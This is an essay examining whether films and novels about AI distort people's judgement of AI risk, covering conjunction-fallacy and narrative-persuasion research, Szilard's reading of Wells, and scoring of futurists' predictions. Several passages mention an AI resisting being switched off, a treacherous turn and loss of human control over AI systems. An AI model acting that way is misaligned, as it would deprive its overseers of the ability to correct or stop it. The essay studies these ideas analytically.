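According to the community site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, as his name for the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for a work of fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a mention of the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argues that the films are a bad starting point for thinking about AI, even though nobody claimed they were true.

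His first argument is that storytellers can't express uncertainty. In his parody of a writer who tries, the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A forecaster would have to write like that, but a novelist has to choose one weapon and one version of everything else. Readers then give all these details one short label, which makes them feel like a single claim.

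His next argument, which also underlies the case of Mortimer Snodgrass, is that a possibility needs a great deal of evidence before it is worth singling out. He describes the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, which means it starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits would bring them to about 1 to 4, and a handful more would make the claim nearly certain. The figure of 100 bits is not a measurement, but someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped the evidence needed to single out that possibility.

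Films also influence what people discuss. *The Matrix* makes people think about robot armies and who will win, rather than how many kinds of mind they might build or how much depends on how they build the first ones. Yudkowsky remarks that making everyone begin by refuting *The Terminator* would be a good way to wreck the discussion. On this argument, the films harm the people who warn about AI.

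Yudkowsky's last argument is that people sometimes treat their memories of fiction as evidence about the real world. He notes that people who saw the *Terminator* films did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But when he asks them to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if they were citing the history of another planet. He made a similar mistake when someone cited a character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels as evidence of what Vinge thought brain implants could do. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character had never existed.

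The argument about uncertainty is sound. The argument about memory depends on how minds work, and his support for it is weaker. He says that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, so a two-hour film should do far more damage. But psychologists have since failed to reproduce many striking results about such small cues. Experiments on scenarios and stories are better evidence.

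### Why a detailed forecast seems likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. Any future that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more probable. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

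Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked half of a group of 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Their average estimate was 2.2 per cent. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent. Adding a cause made the flood easier to believe, but it made the claim less likely to be true. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

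Another of their experiments is even closer to what screenwriters do. The researchers gave 171 students a description of John P., a mild-mannered but secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and said that the police were investigating him. The students ranked four possible findings by probability. For half of them, one finding was that he had killed an employee. The others saw the same finding with a motive added, that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In the first group, 23 per cent ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 50 per cent in the second. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it rules out killings for other reasons, yet it made the crime more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act more convincing when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and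 would not have occurred to people unprompted.

The general effect has been replicated in at least one demanding study. Cheng, Fong and colleagues ran a preregistered study (they published their plan in advance) with 1,032 participants. They used two personality sketches from this line of research, and the results for the best-known one, of a woman called Linda, supported Tversky and Kahneman. They did not repeat the Istanbul test, so we have less direct confirmation that experts make the same error about world events.

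None of the forecasters in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a breakdown that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's figure was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But once a forecaster has thought of an outcome, each added detail can only make the forecast less likely.

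Nonfiction warnings can mislead in the same way, because added detail can make a scenario sound more plausible even though it makes it less probable. Yudkowsky suggests in *Burdensome Details* that because of this effect we might find futurists producing "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell in their books on AI make the danger easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk isn't necessarily the one in those stories.

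People make this mistake less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group the higher figure. That share fell to 25 per cent when the question was about 100 men, and to 11 per cent when students also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Someone worried about a particular AI scenario can do something similar by imagining 100 possible futures, guessing in how many of them AI escapes control in any way, and then guessing in how many it does so in the way the scenario describes.

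### What people take from stories

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a story. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined a candidate winning thought that result more likely than the other group did. The election was close, so a small influence could easily change someone's prediction. Imagining an event might have much less effect on someone who thought it absurd.

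Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues described an invented disease to students. Students who imagined catching it thought themselves more likely to get it if the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely if the symptoms were vague and unfamiliar. Films have made a war against robots easy to picture, but a slow transfer of decisions to software that nobody fully understands is much harder to imagine, and people who try may end up less concerned than before.

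Readers also learn false facts from fiction. In experiments that Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger published in 2003, participants read short stories containing true and false statements about the world, and later took a general knowledge test. They gave a false answer more often if they had read it in a story, and often believed they had known it before the experiment. Marsh and Lisa Fazio later found that warning readers about errors in advance did little to help. But these were incidental facts, which readers had no special reason to question. Viewers are more likely to notice that a film makes a claim about the world if its story is about machines exterminating humanity.

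In a 2000 study, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs that fitted it better afterwards, including beliefs about how dangerous the world is. It made no difference whether the story was presented as fact or as fiction. This suggests that knowing a story is made up protects our beliefs from its influence less than we suppose. However, Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed people were and did not control it, so some readers may have been absorbed because the story fitted what they already thought.

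Markus Appel and Tobias Richter tested in 2007 whether fiction's effects on belief fade. They gave 81 people either a story containing false assertions about the real world or an unrelated story. The false assertions influenced beliefs immediately, and more strongly in people tested two weeks later. Readers also became less sure of their beliefs at first and then recovered their confidence, perhaps because they had forgotten where the idea came from. If so, a film could change a viewer's beliefs weeks after she had decided that it did not convince her. But the sample was small for such a surprising result.

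Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined many studies of this kind in a 2016 meta-analysis. Across 37 studies with more than 7,000 participants, the correlation between exposure to a narrative and beliefs that fitted it was 0.17, so exposure accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in beliefs. The correlations for attitudes and intentions were similar, and fictional stories were about as persuasive as true ones. A single story therefore typically has a modest influence on beliefs. The effects of many films might add up over a lifetime, or later films might add nothing to the effect of earlier ones.

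Stories can also persuade people of things that are true. DW's *How watching movies can change political views* (2024) describes a study in which a film about a wrongly convicted man increased viewers' empathy for prisoners and their support for criminal justice reform. The film tells a true story, so viewers who learned from it that courts convict innocent men learned something correct. Experimenters who put a false assertion in a story can show that readers absorb it, but not how often ordinary fiction makes false assertions.

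The newest large experiments put people in the story themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants spend about six minutes writing about their own lives after a disaster or a policy change, while an AI model suggested how to continue. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, concerned cuts to science funding that delayed a specialist appointment by 14 months. The other, with 894, concerned a cyberattack on satellites. Participants who wrote about the risk felt much closer to it than those who used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The differences were 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations, respectively.

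Opinions about policy changed less predictably. Writing the story moved support for satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance. People who knew little about the subject generally changed more than people who already knew something. If the same is true of AI, films influence the public more than they influence engineers who read test reports, so a critic who finds an effect among filmgoers can't assume it also occurs among researchers. The experimenters did not ask how probable the disasters were, and neither disaster involved AI escaping control.

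### Experiments on films about AI

Very few experiments since 2020 have tested whether fiction about AI changes beliefs about its dangers, and the closest ones did not use whole stories. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults. Participants read that AI could improve lives, that it could "spell the end of humanity", both messages, or neither. They also saw either no pictures or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots, or menacing film AIs (Ultron from the *Avengers* films, and a Terminator beside the logo of Skynet, the military computer that starts the war in the *Terminator* films).

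The frightening pictures had no clear effect on their own, and their effect in combination with the text was small. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful message to 2.22 among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one. The pictures may have reminded people of something they already associated with AI. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19 per cent of respondents to a 2016 American survey had seen none of several AI films. Showing a picture of the Terminator to people who already know the film tells us little about how the film first affected them.

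The same research team interviewed 1,205 of these people again about six months later (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). People who watched more science fiction were no more likely than people who watched less to change their support for AI in either direction, or to describe AI as a danger when asked what first came to mind. Heavy viewers who often discussed technology moved slightly against AI, while those who followed technology news moved slightly in its favour, but together these patterns explained less than 1 per cent of the differences between people. When first interviewed, 11 per cent had named a work of science fiction and about 3 per cent had mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. Those who named fiction were neither more nor less favourable to AI than others with similar backgrounds.

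These results fit poorly with the claim that the public fears AI because of films. But the study was not an experiment, because people chose what to watch, and "science fiction" covers both HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Data, the friendly android in *Star Trek*. Both studies also asked whether people supported developing, funding or banning AI, and someone can support funding AI research while thinking that AI might kill us.

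More recent experiments did deal with extinction, but in news headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, some participants saw five headlines about existential threats, while others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers did not find the distraction that critics such as Ball fear. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the results apply more to journalism than to Hollywood films.

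An experiment could test whether films distort judgement about AI by randomly assigning people to watch either a film about rebellious machines or a thriller on another subject, then asking them that week and again some months later how probable they think particular outcomes are. Asking them to judge a weak and a strong argument for AI danger would also test whether films make people lenient towards alarming arguments. Until someone runs such an experiment, critics have to rely on studies of other subjects, which give better evidence that stories can mislead people than of how far films have misled them about AI.

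### Which way the distortion runs

Screenwriters make several mistakes, which push viewers' judgements in different directions. The most obvious is to make machines malicious. Bostrom's list of disasters includes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals it has "erroneously been given". Nobody in that scenario bears a grudge, so it lacks the kind of motive that made John P.'s crime convincing. Viewers may therefore overrate the risk of a revolt by resentful machines and underrate the risk of a disaster caused by obedient ones. They may also worry less about a chatbot because they find no resentment in it.

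The humanlike robot has a similar effect. SWPS University gives figures from a report on AI in popular culture, in which people's main concerns were AI taking a human form (48 per cent), becoming independent of humans (47 per cent) and forming close relationships with them (45 per cent). The first concern matches films better than it matches the danger, since AI without a body could do most of the same harm. The figures don't show that films caused the concern. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) traces public misunderstanding partly to talk of robots taking over, but also to deeper assumptions about intelligence, humanity and technology that people would hold without films.

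Stories of open war mislead in a more reassuring way. The characters can see an army coming and have time to fight back. People would have no such chance in Bostrom's sudden extinction, and people who gradually lost control of their institutions might not agree on when it had happened. Viewers who expect an AI catastrophe to look like a battle may think they are safe because they don't see one.

In stories, the heroes also usually win. Tversky and Kahneman noted that thinking in scenarios leads people to favour outcomes reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Suppose that keeping an AI system under control requires ten safeguards to work, and that each works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.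 It is easy to tell a story in which they all work. The other 40 per cent is made up of many different failures, few of which would make a good film.

The label "science fiction" can also make people dismiss a claim. H. G. Wells complained in the 1890s that if a writer put human extinction into a tale, every reviewer in London would call the theme utterly impossible. Yudkowsky's experience with *The Terminator* suggests that this still happens. But the evidence is anecdotal, and Brewer's survey does not support this effect, since people who associated AI with fiction were no more favourable to AI than others. Many people may enjoy the films and absorb some of the fear, but still laugh at the idea when someone mentions it.

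### Details, mechanism and the level of risk

There is a strong case against relying on fiction for the details of a scenario. Storytellers must invent details they cannot know, and they choose dramatic ones. Experiments show that people find an account more believable when it includes such details. Anyone who expects humanoid soldiers, a declaration of war or a last-minute rescue should discount those details heavily.

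The evidence about why an AI system might escape control is more mixed. Fiction makes explanations that involve hatred or wounded pride seem better than they are. But a film may also include a cause that doesn't depend on the plot, such as resistance to being switched off, which researchers can test for in real systems. The experiments on stories give viewers reason to look for such tests and to distrust the feeling that a motive must be right because it explains the action.

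We don't know whether films make people overestimate or underestimate the overall risk from AI. Suppose a viewer gives a 6 per cent chance to a war with machines and a 2 per cent chance to a quiet loss of control, for a total of 8 per cent. If films tripled his first estimate and didn't affect the second, the total should be 4 per cent. If films also made his second estimate five times too low, because he has never seen such a thing on a screen, the total should be 2 plus 10, or 12 per cent. Evidence that films exaggerate robot wars supports only the first correction, so it doesn't show whether his total is too high or too low.

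Bostrom's suggestion that the total probability of disaster may need to rise is also incomplete. He moves probability from dramatic disasters to boring ones, but a future in which AI is useful, slightly disappointing and never a threat is boring too, so correcting for good-story bias should also raise the probability of that future. Deciding how to divide the probability taken from robot wars between quiet disasters and uneventful safety requires evidence about AI systems, which the psychology of stories can't provide.

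## How stories can supply sound ideas

Films can distort people's sense of how likely a robot war is and still contain ideas worth having, because estimating odds and thinking of possibilities are separate skills, and plenty of people have only one of them. Karl Popper gave a dramatist's idea and a physicist's idea the same standing until someone tests them. His view doesn't settle whether ideas from stories survive testing more often than idle guesses do.

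### Stories as thought experiments

In a thought experiment, a person imagines a situation and works out what would happen in it. Galileo used one against the old belief that heavier things fall faster. If the belief is true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The belief therefore contradicts itself, which can be shown without a physical experiment.

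The philosopher Tamar Gendler has argued that picturing the falling stones in Galileo's thought experiment lets people draw on knowledge of how objects behave that they have never put into words, which a list of premises would not do. John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that a thought experiment is only an argument with picturesque details added. On his view, a critic can always take the premises out of a story and check them one by one. If Gendler is right, we might learn something true from a story without being able to spell it out fully, and it would then be hard to distinguish from something false that merely feels right.

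The philosopher Catherine Elgin treats works of fiction as long, elaborate thought experiments. One of her examples is Jane Austen, who thought three or four families in a country village were the right material for a novel. With so few people and so little else going on, a reader can see how pride or money affects them.

An author who takes the work seriously has to make later chapters fit earlier ones and give characters motives that readers recognise. In the stricter kinds of science fiction, the machines also have to obey known science or depart from it consistently. An author working within these limits uses real knowledge of how people and things behave. In Isaac Asimov's story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), a computer named Multivac predicts crimes. It warns officials that Joseph Manners will attempt a murder, and they put him under house arrest without telling him what he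 is supposed to be planning. Their actions raise the odds of the crime. Asimov had noticed that acting on a forecast can change the thing forecast. This can also happen without computers, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes its customers empty it.

An obvious objection is that the author can rig the outcome. At the end of Asimov's story, we learn that Multivac set the whole affair in motion because it is tired of everyone's troubles and wants to die. Nothing in the set-up requires this, and Asimov could have ended with a clerk's mistake instead, so the ending is no evidence about what computers want. Elgin's answer to this kind of worry is that laboratory experiments are contrived too, since the experimenter picks the sample and shuts out whatever might interfere. She is right about the conditions, but unlike an author, an experimenter does not choose the result.

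Readers can partly correct for an author's choices by changing the details of a story and checking whether the outcome still follows. If a committee of detectives had made the prediction instead of a computer, the arrest could still have provoked the crime, so that part of the story doesn't depend on Multivac. The ending, however, only follows if Multivac has wishes. The same test works on a film in which a machine fights the people who try to switch it off. Wounded pride would be a motive supplied by the screenwriter, but if the machine fights because it can't finish its task while it is off, the same reason might apply to real machines, and someone could check whether it does.

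Checking a story in this way can expose a contradiction or a neglected consequence, but it can't reveal unknown facts about nature. In the history of the atomic bomb, a novel helped a scientist, but the scientist still lacked a fact that no novelist could have supplied.

### What Szilard took from Wells

In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, scientists learn to produce radioactivity artificially in 1933, industry then runs on atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956. Wells drew partly on existing physics. He dedicated the novel to *The Interpretation of Radium* by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged that long passages came from it.

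Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, read the novel in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls that it made a great impression on him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". He was not working in nuclear physics and did not ask himself whether such things could happen. That same year, a friend told him that humanity could escape its endless wars only by setting out to leave the earth. Szilard replied that if he ever came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system.

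By September 1933 Szilard had fled to London, and he says he had stopped thinking about the book and the conversation. Then he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as moonshine. Szilard walked the streets thinking about this, and stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that there might be an element whose nucleus splits when a neutron hits it and releases two neutrons. Each of those could split another nucleus, and in a large enough lump of the element this process, a nuclear chain reaction, would keep itself going.

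By Szilard's own account, Rutherford's denial prompted the idea, not the novel. The ingredients came from physics. The neutron had been known only since 1932, long after Wells wrote, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013) notes that the report Szilard read that day in *The Times* briefly mentioned using neutrons to transform nuclei. Szilard learned from Wells what the idea would mean if it worked. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He says he knew it had to be secret because he had read Wells.

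Szilard was recalling these events more than 25 years later, and he got some dates wrong. In *Reminiscences* he says that artificial radioactivity was discovered in 1933, just as Wells had foretold, but Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934. A shorter typescript among his papers, *England 1933* (1967), gives 1933 as the year the novel came out, which is 19 years too late. The two accounts agree on the main point, that when he read the book he didn't realise it was a prophecy that might come true.

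Leo Szilard's 1934 letter to the General Electric Company is better evidence of how H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* influenced him than his later recollections, because he wrote it only six months after the walk on which he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. On 17 March 1934, a few days after filing the first of his patent applications, he sent some pages of the novel to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of the company, as holiday reading. He recommended three paragraphs and called the rest of the book rather boring. He wrote that it was of course all moonshine, borrowing Rutherford's word, but that he had reason to believe the writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics better than the scientists. The scientists had conclusive arguments against such uses, he wrote, but were perhaps missing the point.

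Szilard was right about Rutherford, but he did not expect anyone to invest because of a novel. That summer the company's laboratory turned down another of his inventions, a way of making radioactive substances for medicine, partly because it thought the process was hopelessly inefficient. Szilard answered that its estimate was wrong by a factor of at least ten million and that he could prove this from published experiments. He added that if he were wrong by even a factor of ten, he would have no right to the company's full attention.

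Szilard's confidence in the chain reaction also rose and fell with the experiments. He first suspected beryllium because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He then tried indium, which also failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn had found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. He saw at once that the fragments ought to release more neutrons, and cancelled the withdrawal. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected those neutrons. He says that everything Wells had predicted in his novel suddenly seemed real to him only after Hahn's discovery.

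The novel may have mattered more to how Szilard behaved while it was still unclear whether a chain reaction was possible. Early in 1939 he wanted physicists to keep the possibility to themselves, in case Germany built a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same possibility, answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that a 10 per cent chance of dying is not remote, and that he would be alarmed to hear such odds from a doctor treating him for pneumonia. Szilard recalls that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the 10 per cent and still disagreed about secrecy. Having read Wells, Szilard had at least already imagined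 the danger that the precautions were meant to guard against.

The case shows that a scientist can get something valuable from a novel, but not how often this happens. Wells also wrote about time travel, invisibility and a substance that blocks gravity, and physicists read those books too. If one of them spent five years on antigravity because of Wells and got nowhere, we probably wouldn't have his account of it. Even *The World Set Free* mixes sound ideas with doubtful ones. Its bombs go on exploding for weeks, and after the war a conference sets up a world government, at which point Szilard thought the book became "a little, shall I say, utopian".

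### Scoring the novelists

Measuring how well science-fiction writers predict the future requires a record of their misses as well as their hits, because people remember the hits more often. Suppose a novelist thinks up 100 inventions, and ten of them later exist. Newspapers mention the old story whenever the real thing arrives, so readers remember eight of the ten. They remember only three of the 90 that never came, because nothing reminds them of those. Going by memory, readers would put the novelist's success rate at eight out of eleven, or 73 per cent, when it is actually 10 per cent.

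In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, took a more systematic approach and graded the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky says in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work because people often told him that nobody can foresee the distant future. He chose these three because they were famous for entertaining readers, not for having been right. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every technology prediction it could find. Contractors then marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated from 1 to 5 how much it differed from what people expected at the time.

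Arb scored what these writers said they believed about the future in essays, books and interviews. It took nothing from their novels and short stories, so the figures are not a success rate for plots. They cover predictions about events at least 30 years away, and the last column counts only those that graders rated 4 or 5 for difficulty.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Hard predictions correct |
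|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. He also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people running a business from Bali as easily as from London, but he also expected huge factories, perhaps by 2000, that would use fusion power to extract metals from the sea. Heinlein correctly predicted that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but he had predicted elsewhere that the cold would be conquered.

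Karnofsky thinks this record looks fine. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reports for Arb that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Both verdicts depend on debatable choices. If we count the ambiguous predictions as failures, Asimov drops from 44 to 35 per cent and Clarke from 47 to 40. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. The biggest difficulty, as Karnofsky admits, is the lack of a standard for a good score, since getting half right is impressive for bold, detailed predictions but not for coin tosses.

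Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagrees with Arb and Karnofsky and thinks futurists have a poor record. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid selecting only successful ones, and graded their old predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7 per cent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon, who did best of those Luu could score, 10 per cent. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent, citing the same list of predictions that Luu graded. Karnofsky describes two other reviews of Kurzweil, covering forecasts he made in 1999. In one, true and false predictions were about equally common, and in the other, which covered forecasts for 20 years ahead, false ones were nearly three times as common. When graders can differ this much over one man, a difference of a few points between Asimov and Clarke means nothing, and Arb's figures might have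 been much lower with a stricter grader.

Luu also compared good forecasters with bad ones. The bad ones apply one or two big ideas to every subject, know each subject only superficially, and never study their own mistakes. The better ones know their field deeply. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, drew on what he had learned at Amazon and Google, and Luu gives him 50 per cent. But Luu chose the good forecasters from memory and says this may have biased the comparison, so the problem of remembered hits may affect his own work too. He also gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, but Caplan earned this largely by making very cautious predictions, so a high score can be a sign of timidity.

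If Luu is right about deep knowledge, we should ask what a particular writer knew rather than whether the book was fiction. Wells, for example, had read Soddy. We should also expect plots to be less accurate than the essays that Arb scored, because novelists are at least trying to be right when they write essays. No one has measured this, and doing so would be hard because a plot makes no claim that anyone could mark as wrong.

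Karnofsky believes that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he argues that the forecasts behind this belief involve far more work than Asimov's did. He concludes from the scores that even if these forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's, the possibility should be taken seriously. When he wrote this, he was running Open Philanthropy, a funder whose staff had produced some of those forecasts. The scores are averages over whatever the three men chose to write about, including a lot of rocketry, so a 40 per cent hit rate on phones and spacecraft does not mean that any particular claim about AI has a 40 per cent chance of being true. One of the Heinlein predictions that Karnofsky praises, that humanity would not go extinct, could never have been scored as wrong, because no one would have survived to score it.

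### When the plot has already come true

Some defenders of the warnings argue that the critics' rule would also count against concerns about the harms AI already does. People who call AI extinction a distraction often urge us to attend to those harms instead, on the grounds that they are real and extinction is science fiction, but writers had imagined many of them too. In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man finds a machine that draws beautifully, enters one of its drawings in a competition as his nephew's work, and wins. In 2022 an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Police forces now use software to predict crime, as Asimov's fictional computer Multivac did. In the comic-book story "Judgment Day" (1953), an inspector rejects a planet of robots because they discriminate against one another by the colour of their casing, and cyberpunk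 novels are full of overly powerful companies and exploited workers.

The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose we should dismiss any danger that appeared in science fiction before it appeared in the world.
2. Several present harms of AI appeared in science fiction first.
3. So we should have dismissed them.
4. But they are real, so the rule is wrong.

Some of the examples are better than others. "Judgment Day" was about racial segregation in America, and its robots have little in common with a hiring program that has learned bias from old records. Knight's competition is a close match, but people disagree about whether AI art is a harm at all. Predictive policing is the best match. With a loose enough standard, one can find a fictional precedent for anything. The weaker examples don't affect the argument, because a single counterexample refutes a rule without exceptions, and Wells's atomic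 bombs would be enough even if all the AI cases failed. The argument also works against critics who apply the rule only to the dangers they already doubt.

People who call extinction "science-fictional" usually mean that nobody has seen clear signs of it or a path to it that uses only things we understand, and that anyone who finds it credible has probably been trusting stories. Few of them mean that it can't happen because there is a film about it. Examples of present harms that appeared first in fiction weaken this position only a little. They would weaken it a lot if most things that existed only in fiction later became real, but faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity show no sign of doing so. The examples were also chosen because they came true, and nobody has counted the fictional ideas that didn't.

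This leaves a modest reason for doubt. Someone who knows of a danger only from stories should think it about as likely as other, equally broad dangers that people know only from stories. If one in 50 of those turns out to be real, her credence should be about 2 per cent, and learning about Knight and Asimov should hardly change it. Nobody knows the true proportion. This reason for doubt applies only while stories are all she has, because good evidence about the danger itself makes the idea's origin irrelevant. An idea found only in fiction can also gain such evidence later. Atomic bombs existed only in fiction when Szilard read Wells in 1932, but seven years later he was measuring the neutrons released by uranium fission.

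The discount should be larger for scenarios that need several fictional things at once, because each extra requirement makes a scenario less likely. Some accounts of an AI catastrophe rely on molecular machines that no one has built, or on ways of controlling human minds that no one has found. These requirements count against those accounts, but not against the broader claim that people could lose control of AI systems by giving them access to the computers, bank accounts and factories that already exist.

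## Where the main AI risk ideas came from

The debunking argument starts from the claim that fiction produced the belief in AI danger and still sustains it. We can test part of this claim against the historical record, because the people who first stated the ideas left dated letters, lectures and papers, and some named the stories they had read. But this is only a test if we know in advance what the record would look like if the critics were right.

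### How a novel and a paper come to share an idea

Suppose a novel and a scientist's paper both describe machines taking power from their makers. The scientist may have got the idea from the novel and looked for reasons afterwards. If so, we should find that the scientist knew the novel before writing the paper. We might also find that the paper includes details that serve only the novel's plot, or that the scientist kept the same conclusion while changing the reasons for it.

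Alternatively, the scientist may have reached the idea by argument. The earliest version would then contain the premises, and the scientist would revise the conclusion if a premise failed. The novel might come later, or it might come earlier and give the scientist only an illustration.

The novelist and the scientist may also have started from the same premise. Two people who know that a river floods most springs might separately write a novel about a drowned village and a report in favour of a dam. If so, the same core idea should turn up, with different details, among people who had not read each other. In 1966, D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines takes control of the planet. In the same year a writer named Cade argued in earnest that this would happen, according to *AI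 Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas up to 1993 (lukeprog 2012). Cade reasoned that a government which restricted its machine's information would get poor decisions, and one which didn't would hand the country over to the machine. But any nation led by such a machine would dominate the others, so they would all have to follow. Both men were living through the Cold War, so neither needed to copy the other.

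Finally, the novelist may have borrowed the idea from scientists, as Wells did from Soddy. The story would then come after the research and use its vocabulary, and a dedication or list of consultants might name the source.

An idea can also pass through several of these stages, from an argument to a novel and then to another scientist. Its history helps a critic who wants to debunk it only if the idea originated in a story.

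### Why a precedent proves little

Critics usually point to a precedent, a story that contained the idea before any scientist stated it. This is much weaker evidence that the idea came from fiction than it seems, because there is so much science fiction. Suppose that 10,000 stories deal with machines, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of containing something a later reader would accept as a match for a given broad idea. The chance that none of them contains a match is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, which is less than one in 20,000. We would therefore expect to find a precedent even if the scientist had never read any fiction, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1.

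An unusual shared detail is much better evidence. If each story has a one in a million chance of containing it, the chance of finding it somewhere in the 10,000 is about 1 per cent, so a match suggests that one writer had read the other. Teachers detect copying in the same way. Two pupils can both write that 7 times 8 is 56 without copying, but if both write 63 and misspell the same word, the teacher will suspect that one copied from the other.

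Other matches between fiction and AI risk theory are visible only in hindsight. Muehlhauser describes Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, about an intelligent program that spreads between computers, as containing "convergent instrumental subgoals" and a "treacherous turn". Both terms come from Nick Bostrom's work decades later. The description may be fair, but recognizing the modern theory in the novel is easier than learning it from the novel would have been in 1977.

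The record can also mislead in the theorists' favour by understating fiction's influence. Reichenbach observed that scientists publish a tidied version of their thinking, with the premises first. A researcher who got an idea from a film at fourteen and found an argument for it at thirty will normally publish only the argument. The absence of fiction from a paper is therefore weak evidence that fiction played no part, and an author's mention of a story is more informative.

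### Machine takeover

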